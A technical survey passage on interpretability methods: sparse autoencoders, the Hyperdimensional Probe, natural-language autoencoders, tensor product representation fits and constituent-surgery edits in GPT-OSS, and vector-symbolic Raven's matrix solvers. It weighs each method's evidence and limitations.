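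By late 2026 SAEs had become a standard tool with well-known faults. A feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" already encodes the first letter. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several, sometimes usefully, as when "bank" becomes "investment bank" and "river bank". Barez and colleagues report that training the same SAE twice from different random starting points often reproduces fewer than half of its features, though broader groups of related features are more stable. Better reconstruction doesn't reliably make the features more useful.

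This instability is a reason not to treat any one dictionary as the model's own list of concepts, since several dictionaries can rebuild the vectors about equally well. SAEs are still good for exploring. Researchers have used them to compare a model before and after further training and to find features behind misaligned behaviour. When the concept is known in advance, Barez and colleagues consider probes and other supervised methods more reliable. Some researchers have recently trained the language model together with its SAE and forced the directions to be perpendicular, which makes the decomposition unique but changes the model being studied.

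### The Hyperdimensional Probe

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, trained a decoder whose output is a vector symbolic code. A person can query the code by unbinding, without training a separate probe for each concept. Their main test used analogies such as "Denmark:krone = Mexico:peso", built from known pairs including countries and currencies, verbs and tenses, and numbers and their doubles.

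The codebook assigned a random vector of 4,096 +1s and −1s to each of 2,996 concepts. The target code for the example was the sign of

Denmark⊙krone + Mexico⊙peso.

The language model received the analogy without its last word. Bronzini and colleagues took the final token's vectors from the upper half of the model's layers, sorted them into five groups of similar vectors, averaged each group and added the five averages. In OLMo-2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, this compressed 33 vectors of 5,120 numbers each into one. They then trained a small neural network to turn the compressed vector into the target code. On new examples, the network got 92% to 94% of the signs right, depending on the language model. The baseline for comparison is 75%, which the network scored on scrambled inputs while giving nearly the same output every time.

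Multiplying the code by "Mexico" should leave "peso" plus noise. If the code is exact, the result has a similarity of about 0.5 to "peso", while unrelated concepts typically score within about 0.02 of zero. The program accepts any match above 0.1. It tries unbinding with the different words in the prompt and chooses the best attempt partly by comparing the results with the correct answer, which gives it some help.

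For the final test, Bronzini and colleagues reworded the analogies as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". The table gives the percentage of missing words each method found.

| Language model | Model's own next word | Vocabulary readout | SAE, ten strongest features | Hyperdimensional Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 26.7 | 30.0 | 6.3 | 69.2 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 36.9 | 41.3 | 20.5 | 77.8 |
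| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 46.7 | 59.5 | 89.1 |
| Phi-4 | 51.9 | 58.5 | 74.9 | 88.7 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 52.9 | 71.4 | 52.6 | 87.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.1 | 77.3 | 60.4 | 86.6 |
| Average | 35.2 | 54.2 | 45.7 | 83.2 |

The vocabulary readout, better known as the logit lens, multiplies an internal vector by the matrix the model uses at its last layer to choose a word. It shows which word the model would produce if it stopped early, so it can miss concepts that the model isn't about to output. The logit lens found no relevant concept in about 30% of the analogies, compared with 12% for the Hyperdimensional Probe. The SAEs reached a comparable average, 82%, only when Bronzini and colleagues counted the 100 strongest features.

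The comparison favours the new method because only its training included the right answers. A fairer comparison would include an ordinary probe trained on the same 2,996 concepts, but Bronzini and colleagues didn't test one. Without that test, we can't tell how much the vector symbolic code contributes.

The decoder may also have memorized answers during training, a problem that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are designed to detect. The test changed the wording of the analogies but reused the pairs from training. If the language model's vector encodes only that the prompt is about Mexico and currencies, the decoder may supply "peso" from its own memory. Bronzini and colleagues found the answer 8% of the time with scrambled vectors, and found unrelated concepts 10% of the time when they searched for them. These checks show that the output depends on the vector, but not that "peso" came from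 it. A control task would retrain the decoder with the currencies randomly reassigned among countries. Another good test would hold some pairs out of training.

There is weak evidence both for and against the idea that the decoder only recites memorised pairs. In about 2% of cases, the method paired a word with a partner from the wrong kind of analogy, as if it had answered "Canberra" when asked about the language of Australia. Bronzini and colleagues attribute this to memorised pairs. But for Llama 4 and OLMo-2, the method found nothing in about 90% of the number analogies, although those pairs were in its training data too. A decoder that only recited pairs should have done better, unless the models' vectors made the numbers hard to tell apart.

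This doubt matters most where the method is most promising, when the probe finds a concept that the model didn't output. Asked to complete "king is to queen as son is to", OLMo-2 ranked "daughter" 37th among its predictions for the next word, yet the probe found both "son" and "daughter". The model may have represented an answer that it didn't give, or the decoder may have memorized the pair.

In a second study, Bronzini and colleagues looked at how Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 answer questions about short passages. The codes bundled the nouns, verbs and adjectives read so far, without binding. This decoder was much less accurate, with an average cosine of 0.53 to the target for Llama, against 0.24 with scrambled inputs. After Llama had written its answer, the decoded concepts were 4.8% less similar to those in the question than before, and 8.0% less similar when the answer was wrong. Bronzini and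 colleagues suggest that the model makes errors because it loses focus on the question. However, answer quality correlated only weakly (0.2) with the share of question concepts. If wrong answers tend to be longer, that alone could also produce a larger drop, because more text would separate the question from the point where the concepts are decoded.

The decoder runs in one direction only, so it can't change the language model's vectors. For a preliminary steering test, the team trained a version that also converts codes back into those vectors. They removed the direction for one language from the model's vectors and added the direction for another. The output was in the intended language about 64% of the time on average, ranging from 20% to 96% across language pairs. In one case, a French fragment about a place in Utah led to Spanish text about a village on the Costa del Sol, so the change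 may have affected more than the language. The test shows that some directions found this way influence the model, but it used single labels, not the bound pairs of the analogy study.

### Describing vectors in sentences

Other methods have a language model describe internal vectors in ordinary English. Patchscopes, from 2024, uses the model that produced the vector. It gives the model a pattern of repetitions, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and replaces the model's own vector for the question mark with the vector being studied. The model tends to continue with whatever that vector encodes. But the model wasn't trained on transplanted vectors, so the description may be distorted.

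LatentQA therefore trains the describer on vectors paired with questions and answers. *Activation Oracles* (2025) uses a wider mix of training tasks, including guessing neighbouring tokens and answering questions about a model's instructions. Its tests use questions whose answers don't appear in the text the target model was reading. This guards against a describer that reconstructs the text from the vector and answers from that text alone, which the inversion results suggest is possible. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this shortcut was common and severe in existing describers.

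Natural language autoencoders, a method from Anthropic, need no question-and-answer pairs. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains, one model, the verbaliser, turns an internal vector h into a description z, and another, the reconstructor, turns z back into a vector. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training minimises the average of

|h − R(z)|²,

where R(z) is the reconstructed vector. English takes the place of the SAE's dictionary.

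A small error shows that the description carries enough information to rebuild much of the vector, but not that the description is true. If the verbaliser wrote "violin" for every vector about dogs, the reconstructor could learn to turn "violin" back into those vectors without error. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both models first train on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each vector. Anthropic added this step because training was unstable without it. The step also gives words their usual meanings at the start, but later training rewards only reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately instead of relying on one score for the whole.

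*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined the difference between identifying a vector and describing it truthfully. For each of 40 conversations, the researchers scored the description of a vector against descriptions of eight others, and the correct description scored higher in all 320 comparisons. When they matched descriptions against all 40 vectors, the correct vector ranked first in 95% of cases, compared with 2.5% by chance. They then made one claim in a description false. They had predicted that the score would not separate the true version from the false one, because training rewards only what distinguishes one vector from another. They summarize the outcome as "identification without discrimination".

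Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training a verbaliser makes its descriptions more useful for predicting what a model will do, but also adds more unsupported details. Their alternative trains the verbaliser to narrow the range of vectors that fit a description, whereas the standard method scores a single best guess. On three families of models, it kept the gains and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

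*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether descriptions reveal that a model has hidden knowledge, followed a misleading hint or silently made something up. Drawing on several layers and positions, and discouraging false claims, improved the results. Scores on all the tests rose early in training, but some later fell.

### What a list of concepts leaves out

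A decoder can correctly name every concept in a scene and still miss how they are related. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, imagine a duck perched on a capybara. Adding a vector for "duck" to one for "capybara" gives the same sum whichever animal is on top. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with one feature for each animal would therefore list the same features in either case.

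A network that distinguishes the scenes needs some form of binding. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss one that stores

r = Ax + By,

where x is the animal on top, y is the animal underneath, and A and B are fixed matrices. Let duck be (1, 2) and capybara (3, 1). If A leaves a vector alone and B swaps its two numbers, the duck on the capybara becomes (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (2, 5), and the capybara on the duck becomes (3, 1) + (2, 1) = (5, 2). Language models may do something similar when their attention layers copy information from one token's vector into another's.

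An SAE trained on many such sums would probably learn two features for ducks, one for A times the duck vector and one for B times it. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. Together they record which animal is on top. But someone who names features by looking at example texts might label both "duck". The list of labels would then again be the same for both scenes, even though the vector and the SAE still encode which animal is on top.

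The Hyperdimensional Probe uses binding, but its analogy codes don't record direction either, because Mexico⊙peso equals peso⊙Mexico. For ordinary sentences, Bronzini and colleagues suggest using parts of speech as roles. Their example encodes "The city of Turin is in Italy" by binding both "Turin" and "Italy" to the role of proper noun, so "The city of Italy is in Turin" would get the same code. Separate roles for the place and its surroundings would fix this, but the designer has to know in advance that the distinction matters.

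A search for nameable concepts may also miss some relations. A network could mark two tokens as belonging together by giving them matching identity tags. The tags would have no meaning of their own, so nobody could name them from example texts. Other relations are found by comparing vectors, which a decoder that reads one vector at a time can't do. In BERT, an earlier language model from Google, researchers compared two words' vectors to recover how far apart the words are in a sentence's grammatical tree.

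Echo features could also mislead anyone who tries to change a model's behaviour. Suppose a layer adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's vector. A probe for toxic text trained only on the last, harmless word of each sentence will learn the transformed direction, because that direction carries the evidence of toxicity. The probe may predict toxic continuations well, but removing that direction may do little if the model relies more on the original one when it chooses the next word. This example is hypothetical, but Wattenberg and Viégas cite several studies in which the best direction for predicting a behaviour was not the best one for controlling it.

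## Replacement and editing experiments: whether networks use the structure

A successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe finds. A more direct test is to replace the vector. If the vector for "cats chase dogs" is a sum of three bound pairs, an experimenter should be able to calculate a substitute from the three words and their roles, and the network should behave the same with the substitute as with the original. The experimenter can then change one pair in the sum, say by making "birds" the object, and check whether the network behaves as it would if given "cats chase birds".

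### Fitting a formula to a network

Tom McCoy, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Paul Smolensky introduced a method of this kind, DISCOVER ("dissecting compositionality in vector representations"), in 2019. McCoy and colleagues extended it to large language models in 2026. They explain it with a small network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder reads the list and produces a single vector. Its decoder writes the reversed list from that vector alone, so the vector must hold both the letters and their order.

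The experimenter starts by guessing the fillers and roles. The fillers here are the letters, and the roles might be positions counted from the left. A training program then fits the formula

W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + ...) + b

to the encoder's vectors. The part in brackets is a tensor product representation (TPR), with one filler vector f and one role vector r for each letter in the list. The matrix W turns the resulting table into a vector of the right length. It also allows for any rotation or stretching of the space. The program adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and the fixed vector b to make the squared distance from the encoder's vectors as small as possible.

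Finally, the experimenter gives the decoder the fitted vectors for new lists. The fitting did not involve the decoder, so the decoder could not have adapted to the substitutes. The score is the share of lists for which the decoder still writes the whole output correctly.

A good score is not guaranteed, because the formula restricts how the vectors can relate to one another. With left-to-right positions, for example, the vectors for four lists must satisfy QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ. Subtracting QS removes the Q in first place and subtracts an S in second place, and adding VS puts V first and cancels the subtracted S. There is no reason to expect a network without TPR structure to satisfy equations like this.

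McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes. The table shows the role each scheme gives to M in the list Q M Z C and how many roles it needs for lists of up to six letters.

| Role scheme | Role of M in Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | second | 6 |
| Right-to-left | third from last | 6 |
| Two-sided | second from the left and third from the right | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
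| Bag of words | present | 1 |

For each of ten trained copies of the reversing network, the decoder got at least 99.98% of the lists right with two-sided positions. It did nearly as well with positions counted from the right but poorly with positions counted from the left, which makes sense for a network that has to start with the last letter.

In the main letter experiments, McCoy and colleagues trained four kinds of network on each of three tasks: copying, reversing and interleaving. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the two ends, so Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. One of the networks was a transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each letter and may be able to do the tasks without packing several letters into one vector, so they also built a version whose decoder had access only to the vector at the first position.

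Two-sided positions worked for all twelve combinations of network and task. The lowest average score was 0.973, for the restricted transformer on reversing, and the other eleven were above 0.99. The neighbour scheme always did worse despite having 35 times as many roles, so the number of adjustable parameters alone doesn't explain the good fits.

As a control, McCoy and colleagues trained the same kinds of network to sort letters into alphabetical order, a task in which the original order doesn't matter. The bag-of-words scheme, which had failed on the other tasks, gave reasonably good substitutes. Two-sided positions still did better for most networks, so those networks' vectors kept some information about the original order. The best scheme for each kind of network scored between 0.871 and 0.979, which may mean that these networks have only a rough TPR structure or that they use roles nobody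 tried.

A high score shows that the formula captures what the decoder needs, but the formula may also encode distinctions that the network does not. For example, two-sided positions would fit a network that counted only from the left, because they include the position from the left. McCoy and colleagues therefore claim only that some TPR fits these networks, not that they have found the simplest one.

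A wrong guess about roles can also hide real structure. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) replaced the guess with a second network that reads the input and assigns each symbol a role from a list it learns. They tested it on SCAN, an artificial task that turns commands such as "jump opposite left" into actions (turn left, turn left, jump). The best hand-made scheme, neighbours, preserved the right actions for only 44% of commands, and two-sided positions did so for 11%. Learned roles reached 95%, or 92% when each symbol had to have exactly one role. Editing the vectors according to the learned roles also changed the actions as predicted. But Soulos and colleagues found evidence against this kind of structure in popular sentence-embedding models, which convert a sentence into one vector.

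### Full stops in seven language models

A language model has a vector for every token at every layer, so it is not obvious which one to replace. McCoy and colleagues began with the full stop, the first token after the whole sentence. They took its vectors from five layers in each of seven models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b. The inputs were lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and longer sentences with passives and subordinate clauses.

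These models have no component that reconstructs a sentence from the vector for its full stop alone, so McCoy and colleagues trained a separate reader network to do it. From the real vectors, the reader reproduced every simple sentence, typically more than 85% of the lists, and typically more than half of the complex sentences word for word. McCoy and colleagues then gave the reader fitted vectors, which it had not seen in training.

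With the roles subject, verb and object, the reader again got every simple sentence right. On lists, it did about as well with two-sided positions as with the real vectors. On complex sentences, two-sided positions worked clearly better than roles based on grammar, even when McCoy and colleagues trained new readers to write out the sentence's grammatical tree. The full stop's vector therefore seems to hold mainly word order, and a later step that needs the grammar would have to derive it from that order.

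The reader did better on complex sentences with the fitted vectors than with the real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reproduced 71% of the sentences from the real vectors and 96% from the fitted ones, although it had trained only on the real ones. McCoy and colleagues think that each real vector is an imperfect TPR. They suggest that the reader learns to rely on the regular part and that the irregularities cause its mistakes. The formula produces only the regular part. Similarly, a straight line fitted to scattered measurements can be closer to the true values than most of the measurements are.

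This is a plausible explanation, but the formula has an advantage because it starts from the correct words in the correct places, so it restores any word the model's vector has lost. The 96% shows that the reader has learned a regular code, and the 71% measures how much the reader can recover from what the model stored.

### Replacing the input to GPT-OSS

The full-stop experiments show what a specially trained reader can use, which may differ from what the language model uses. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment in which GPT-OSS itself had to work with the substitutes. They gave it six tasks:

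- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- syllogisms, with a choice of four conclusions
- predicting the output of a short Python program
- turning an active sentence into a passive one
- changing a sentence from past to present tense
- turning a statement into a yes-or-no question

The researchers replaced the vectors at all 25 layers for all of the input except the fixed instructions and worked examples. GPT-OSS then had to write its answer from the substitutes. The experiment covers only one model because it took more than 3,000 hours of processing time on high-end GPUs.

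The most successful scheme assumed that each token's vector encodes that token and every earlier one. Each role combined the encoded token's place in the task with the place of the token whose vector stores it. In "The spy helped the poet", for instance, the vector for "poet" contains "spy" bound to a role that means roughly "the subject noun, as stored at the object noun". Schemes in which each vector encoded only its own token usually did worse, as did schemes that recorded only word order.

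With the best scheme, GPT-OSS answered almost as accurately from the substitutes as from its own vectors. The largest gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Accuracy could miss some differences between the two sets of answers. GPT-OSS gets only 76% of the syllogisms right with its own vectors, and it could get the same score with the substitutes while making different mistakes.

A hand-written program supplied the roles by labelling each word as, for example, an adjective that modifies the object. These labels can't explain the success by themselves, because the fit only tries to match the model's own vectors. If those vectors were the same whether an adjective belonged to the subject or the object, matching them would not require the fitted vectors to differ. The labels do, however, limit the experiment to tasks that people know how to label.

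The best scheme also had more roles than its closest rival in five of the six tasks. In the syllogism task it had fewer (1,772 against 1,956) and still did better, so the extra roles are unlikely to fully explain its advantage.

### Editing one part of a vector

Replacing everything at once shows that a TPR is sufficient for the behaviour. To show that the individual parts matter, the experimenter has to change one of them. Because a TPR is a sum, this takes one subtraction and one addition:

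new vector = network's vector for Q M Z − (Z in third place) + (U in third place).

The edit starts from the network's own vector, and only the two bound pairs come from the formula. Soulos and colleagues developed this kind of edit and later named it constituent surgery. The edit changes every number in the vector by a calculated amount, so it doesn't assume that the third letter has its own group of numbers. If the network uses the structure, it should now behave as if it had been given Q M U.

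The letter networks did so almost every time. In GPT-OSS, the edits were more complicated because the formula places each word in the vectors of all later tokens as well as its own. Turning "spy" into "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet" means editing the vectors of every token from "spy" to the full stop, at every layer. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and GPT-OSS gave the intended output 90.3% of the time on average. The table gives some of the results.

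| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Call a different function in a program | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

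In one case, the model was given −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14. An edit to its vectors changed the 3 to 8, making the correct answer −34. The edit did not insert −34 itself, so the model had to calculate the new answer from the changed number. Moving a relative clause from a singular noun to a plural one is also informative, because the verb inside the clause has to change too.

McCoy and colleagues then repeated the edits but changed only the vectors of the edited words, without changing the traces of those words in later tokens. Replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own vectors and to spread information about sentence structure over many tokens. An experimenter who looked at one token at a time could easily find the words but miss how they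 fit together.

A further test checked whether the edits change a word's grammatical role or only its position in the sentence. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to describe "librarian" shifts it from fifth word to eighth. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move produces the same shift, but the grammatical change is different. If only position mattered, an edit calculated for one sentence should also work on the other.

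For these sentences in the present-tense task, the right edit always worked and the borrowed edit never did. The difference was smaller for relative clauses, where in the worst case two borrowed edits succeeded 39% and 61% of the time, compared with 98% and 100% for the right ones. GPT-OSS evidently uses grammatical roles here, but the vectors for some roles may be similar enough to substitute for each other.

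These edits are much better evidence than a successful probe that the network causally uses the structure, because they change the model's own output. They also count against Fodor and McLaughlin's view that a part must be literally present to have an effect, since they work without locating a separate copy of "popular" anywhere in the vector.

### Deriving four other methods from one fit

If language models store sentences as TPRs, the TPR should explain why other methods for studying their vectors work. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested this on four methods: vector analogies, linear probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and activation patching. For each model, they fitted a TPR formula and used it to calculate a version of each method.

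The experiments tested small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, on sequences of six numbers. They also tested three embedding models and three language models, all larger, on sentences such as "the linguist will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. In the small networks, the decoder got 99.97% of the sequences right from the fitted vectors. The formula accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the embedding models' vectors and 64% to 74% of the variation in the language models' vectors for the full stop.

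The best-known vector analogy is that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "queen". To see why whole sentences should behave in the same way, take four of them:

- A: the doctor will see the chef
- B: the doctor will help the pilot
- C: the lawyer will help the pilot
- D: the lawyer will see the chef

If each vector has the form W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + ...) + b, then C − B is

W((lawyer − doctor)⊗subject).

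The verb, the object and b are the same in both sentences, so they cancel in C − B. Adding this difference to A replaces "doctor" with "lawyer" in the subject role, so A − B + C = D.

Zhang and McCoy first confirmed that the networks' own vectors behave this way. For the number sequences, the vector nearest to A − B + C was the right one 99.2% of the time. They then used the formula to calculate the difference between the vectors for B and C, without running the network on either, and got results at least as good. In the embedding model ModernBERT, the calculated differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to the real ones.

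A linear probe can also be calculated directly from the formula. It inverts W as far as possible, unbinds one role, and compares the result with the filler vectors. Since each step is linear, the three combine into a single matrix. For two of the larger models, the calculated probes scored within two percentage points of trained probes in every role. But for the subject role in ModernBERT, the calculated probe scored 89.6% and the trained one 99.3%.

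Both kinds of probe had low accuracy at the same positions in some of the small networks. In one network that reversed its input, the trained probe identified the first number 58.7% of the time and the calculated probe 57.3%. Yet the network's decoder reproduced nearly every sequence from the fitted vectors, so it could use information that the linear probes missed.

Undoing W is the weakest step in the derivation. In the small networks, W compresses a table of 4,096 numbers into a vector of 256 or 512, so no inverse can recover every possible table exactly. Zhang and McCoy used an approximate inverse and tuned it on a batch of real vectors. They report that it works but offer no principled explanation, though they mention that the tables for real inputs may fill only a small part of the space of possible tables.

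The constructed SAEs had one feature for each pair of a word and a role, such as "actor as subject". They accounted for 96% of the variation in the vectors on average, slightly less than trained ones. In 94.9% to 99.98% of comparisons, depending on the model, the constructed features were more active when the right word was in the right role. Ordinary SAEs scored between 72.5% and 97.9%, but their features were not specified in advance.

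Activation patching copies a vector from one run of a model into another to test whether it carries the relevant information. Zhang and McCoy gave three language models prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". A second prompt replaced "linguist" with "actor". They calculated one prompt's vectors from the other's by changing the subject in the formula, instead of running the model on both prompts. Across layers and positions, the effects of the calculated and real patches correlated at 0.9998 or higher. Some of this agreement arises because patching has little effect at many positions under either method, but the calculated patches also reproduced how the important information moves from the subject in early layers to the last token in later ones.

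The results support the idea that the vectors are sums of parts, but most of these results would also hold without binding. Suppose a network had memorised a separate, unrelated vector for every word in every role, so that "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object" had no reusable "doctor" in common. The shared parts of sentences B and C would still cancel, and swapping one part for another would still work. McCoy and colleagues' edits have the same limitation.

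### Combinations missing from the fit

To test whether the networks used reusable parts or memorised pairs, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations when they fitted the formula. For the letter networks, the withheld combinations included C in third place, but the remaining lists still had C in other places and other letters in third place. If the network binds letters to positions systematically, the formula should be able to calculate the vector for C in third place from what it learned about each separately. This would not work if the network had an arbitrary vector for each pair, because the other pairs would contain no information about this one.

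The baseline is a guesser that is given the letters in the list and the positions of the familiar ones. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the data used for the fit never had A, C or D in those positions. The guesser can place M, Q and W, but the other three letters can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so it is right one time in six. With n unfamiliar letter-position pairs, its chance of being right is 1/n!, which is 100% for one pair, 50% for two and under 1% for five. Only lists with several unfamiliar pairs are therefore a hard test.

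McCoy and colleagues first checked the method on two small networks whose encoders they had built. One encoder was a true TPR, and the other used a random vector for each pair. DISCOVER fitted both well when all the pairs were familiar. On unfamiliar pairs, it still fitted the TPR well but failed completely on the random vectors. Testing on unfamiliar pairs can therefore show that a network has reusable parts, which an ordinary replacement score can't.

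The trained networks mostly passed. All the letter networks stayed well above the guesser as the number of unfamiliar pairs grew, except the standard transformer on the interleaving task. The full-stop vectors passed in all seven language models, except at the first layer in some cases. GPT-OSS passed on every task except arithmetic. In the trial runs that McCoy and colleagues used to choose settings, the arithmetic fit scored 43% on problems with two unfamiliar pairs, below the guesser's 50%. The fits for the other five tasks scored between 94% and 100%.

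Arithmetic also had the largest gap in the replacement experiment. One possible reason is that GPT-OSS starts to combine the numbers while still processing the problem. A vector that holds a partial result, such as the product of 3 and −4, is no longer a simple sum of separate contributions from 3 and −4.

For language models, success depended on how McCoy and colleagues did the fitting. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, W can act as a lookup table with a separate entry for every pair, which fits the familiar pairs perfectly but doesn't generalize to new ones. They therefore added a penalty that pushes the fit to use as few dimensions as possible. In trial runs on three models with five unfamiliar pairs per example, the score was 0% without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. The penalty can't supply the missing vectors, so the higher score has to come from regularities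 in the model. Anyone who fits the formula without the penalty could wrongly conclude that those regularities are absent.

Zhang and McCoy ran a similar test on their number sequences. On sequences with at least one unfamiliar pair, scores averaged 94% and ranged from 82% to 100%. Many of those sequences probably had only one unfamiliar pair, so this test is easier.

### Whether a flexible fit can find structure anywhere

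In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues argued that matching a network to an algorithm can prove very little. They proved that, under mild assumptions, a sufficiently complicated mapping can match any network to any algorithm. They also trained such mappings on language models with random weights. By the usual test, these models perfectly matched an algorithm for choosing the right name to complete a sentence, although they could not do the task at all.

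Another problem is that many different explanations of the same network can pass the standard tests. Maxime Méloux and colleagues found this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to search through the possible explanations.

The first criticism applies much less to DISCOVER than to the mappings that Sutter and colleagues studied. Once the experimenter has chosen the roles, the formula can only multiply fillers by roles, add the results and apply one linear map. It is fitted to reproduce the network's vectors, without using the results of any edits, whereas distributed alignment search, a popular alternative, trains its mapping directly on the success of interventions. DISCOVER also fails when the roles are wrong, as it did with the neighbour scheme, even though that scheme offered 729 roles.

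These restrictions aren't enough by themselves, because DISCOVER also fitted the encoder that had a random vector for every pair. Testing on the withheld pairs exposes that false match, so it is the best answer to Sutter and colleagues. Where the trained networks pass, the fit has predicted vectors for combinations that weren't used in fitting, which a mapping that only memorises can't do.

A useful further control would be to fit full-stop vectors from a language model with random weights. Even an untrained transformer adds transformed copies of its input vectors, so some of the systematic structure might come from the architecture rather than from training. This concern applies less to the GPT-OSS edits, since an untrained model has no correct answers to change.

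Learning the roles automatically makes the first criticism harder to answer. In Soulos and colleagues' method, the network that assigns roles reads the whole input and can do some of the analysis itself, so a good fit could come partly from that network. Requiring it to choose one role from a fixed list limits how much it can contribute, and the edits provide an independent check.

Several formulas can still fit the same network despite the restriction and the withheld pairs, so the problem that Méloux and colleagues raised remains, as McCoy and colleagues accept. All the main vector symbolic architectures, including Plate's, are TPRs followed by a particular linear map, which W could supply. A good fit therefore supports the whole family, but it can't show which member a network uses. It also doesn't explain how the vectors arise, since most networks have no step that computes a tensor product.

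The largest open question is how far the results extend beyond simple material. The sentences came from small grammars filled with job titles and a few verbs, and a short symbolic program could solve every task perfectly. Ordinary writing contains idioms, ambiguity and half-finished thoughts, for which nobody has a complete list of roles. Zhang and McCoy found good fits to embedding models, but only for one sentence pattern, so their results do not settle the doubts Soulos and colleagues raised about earlier embedding models.

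### Approximate symbols

McCoy and colleagues place their results between two older positions. Eliminativists hold that symbols are at best a rough description of what networks do, and that a good theory can omit them. Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only if it implements one. McCoy and colleagues prefer limitivism, which Smolensky proposed in 1988. On this view, networks approach symbol systems in some ideal limit, such as unlimited training or zero noise, but real networks only approximate them.

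Their evidence is that the edits in GPT-OSS usually worked but failed about one time in ten, and that the reader did better with the fitted vectors than with the real ones. The first finding has other possible explanations. The experimenters' roles may have been slightly wrong, and GPT-OSS could be following some other set of symbols more exactly. GPT-OSS also makes mistakes on unedited input, so some edits may have failed for reasons unrelated to its symbols. The reader's results are better evidence because they show both a regular code and deviations from it in the same vectors.

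It is less clear whether the deviations from the formula do anything useful. In one of Zhang and McCoy's small networks, the formula missed about a sixth of the variation in the vectors, but the decoder still got every sequence right without that part. In the language models, the formula missed 26% to 36% of the variation, and these models do far more than store subjects, verbs and objects. McCoy and colleagues suggest that some of the deviations help a network combine strict rules with looser statistical knowledge, which purely symbolic programs do badly. Their experiments can't test this, because strict rules were enough for every task.

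If networks build their vectors from reusable fillers and roles, it seems odd that they often do badly on familiar words in unfamiliar roles. In a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. But McCoy and colleagues withheld combinations only from the formula, and the networks had already trained on them. A network might develop systematic vectors for the combinations in its training data without being able to produce the right vector for a new one.

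Word2vec, an early method that learns one vector per word, can produce vectors with a structure that it does not itself use. Suppose that its vectors satisfy "king" − "man" + "woman" = "queen". If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, an observer could still calculate its vector from the other three, but word2vec would have no reason to learn that vector.

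## Neuro-symbolic models whose vectors have assigned meanings

McCoy and colleagues had to guess which fillers and roles their networks used, because nobody had chosen them. Some neuro-symbolic models avoid this by fixing part of the code in advance. The designer writes a codebook, such as one with a vector for each colour, or reserves an axis for each property, and trains the rest of the system to use these assignments. The Hyperdimensional Probe also has a codebook, but it only translates vectors that a language model has already produced. In most of the systems below, the output depends on the coded vectors, so anyone with the codebook can read the steps that led to the output.

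### Solving picture puzzles with vector arithmetic

A Raven's matrix is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. The solver has to find the pattern in the first two rows and choose the missing picture from a list of candidates. I-RAVEN, a large computer-generated set of these puzzles, offers eight candidates per puzzle. Each picture contains up to nine shapes, and separate rules govern attributes such as colour, size and number. An attribute may stay constant along a row, change in equal steps, or follow arithmetic, with the third value being the sum or difference of the first two. The same three values may also appear in each row in a different order.

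In 2023 Michael Hersche and colleagues at IBM published the neuro-vector-symbolic architecture, which solves these puzzles in two stages. A neural network recognises the shapes and describes them with vectors from a fixed codebook, then hand-programmed rules operate on those vectors. *Towards Learning Abductive Reasoning using VSA Distributed Representations* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor, the Abductive Rule Learner with Context-awareness (ARLC), which learns the rules.

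ARLC encodes numbers so that binding their vectors adds them. Each vector has 1,024 positions, divided into four blocks of 256, and each block contains a single 1. Binding two vectors adds the positions of their 1s block by block, starting again from zero after 255. For example, if the vector for the value 1 has its first block's 1 at position 5, the vector for 2 has it at position 10 and the vector for 3 at position 15. Binding the vectors for 2 and 3 puts the 1 at position 25, which matches the vector for 5. Unbinding subtracts the positions in the same way. The codebook lists the vector for every value, so a person can look up any result.

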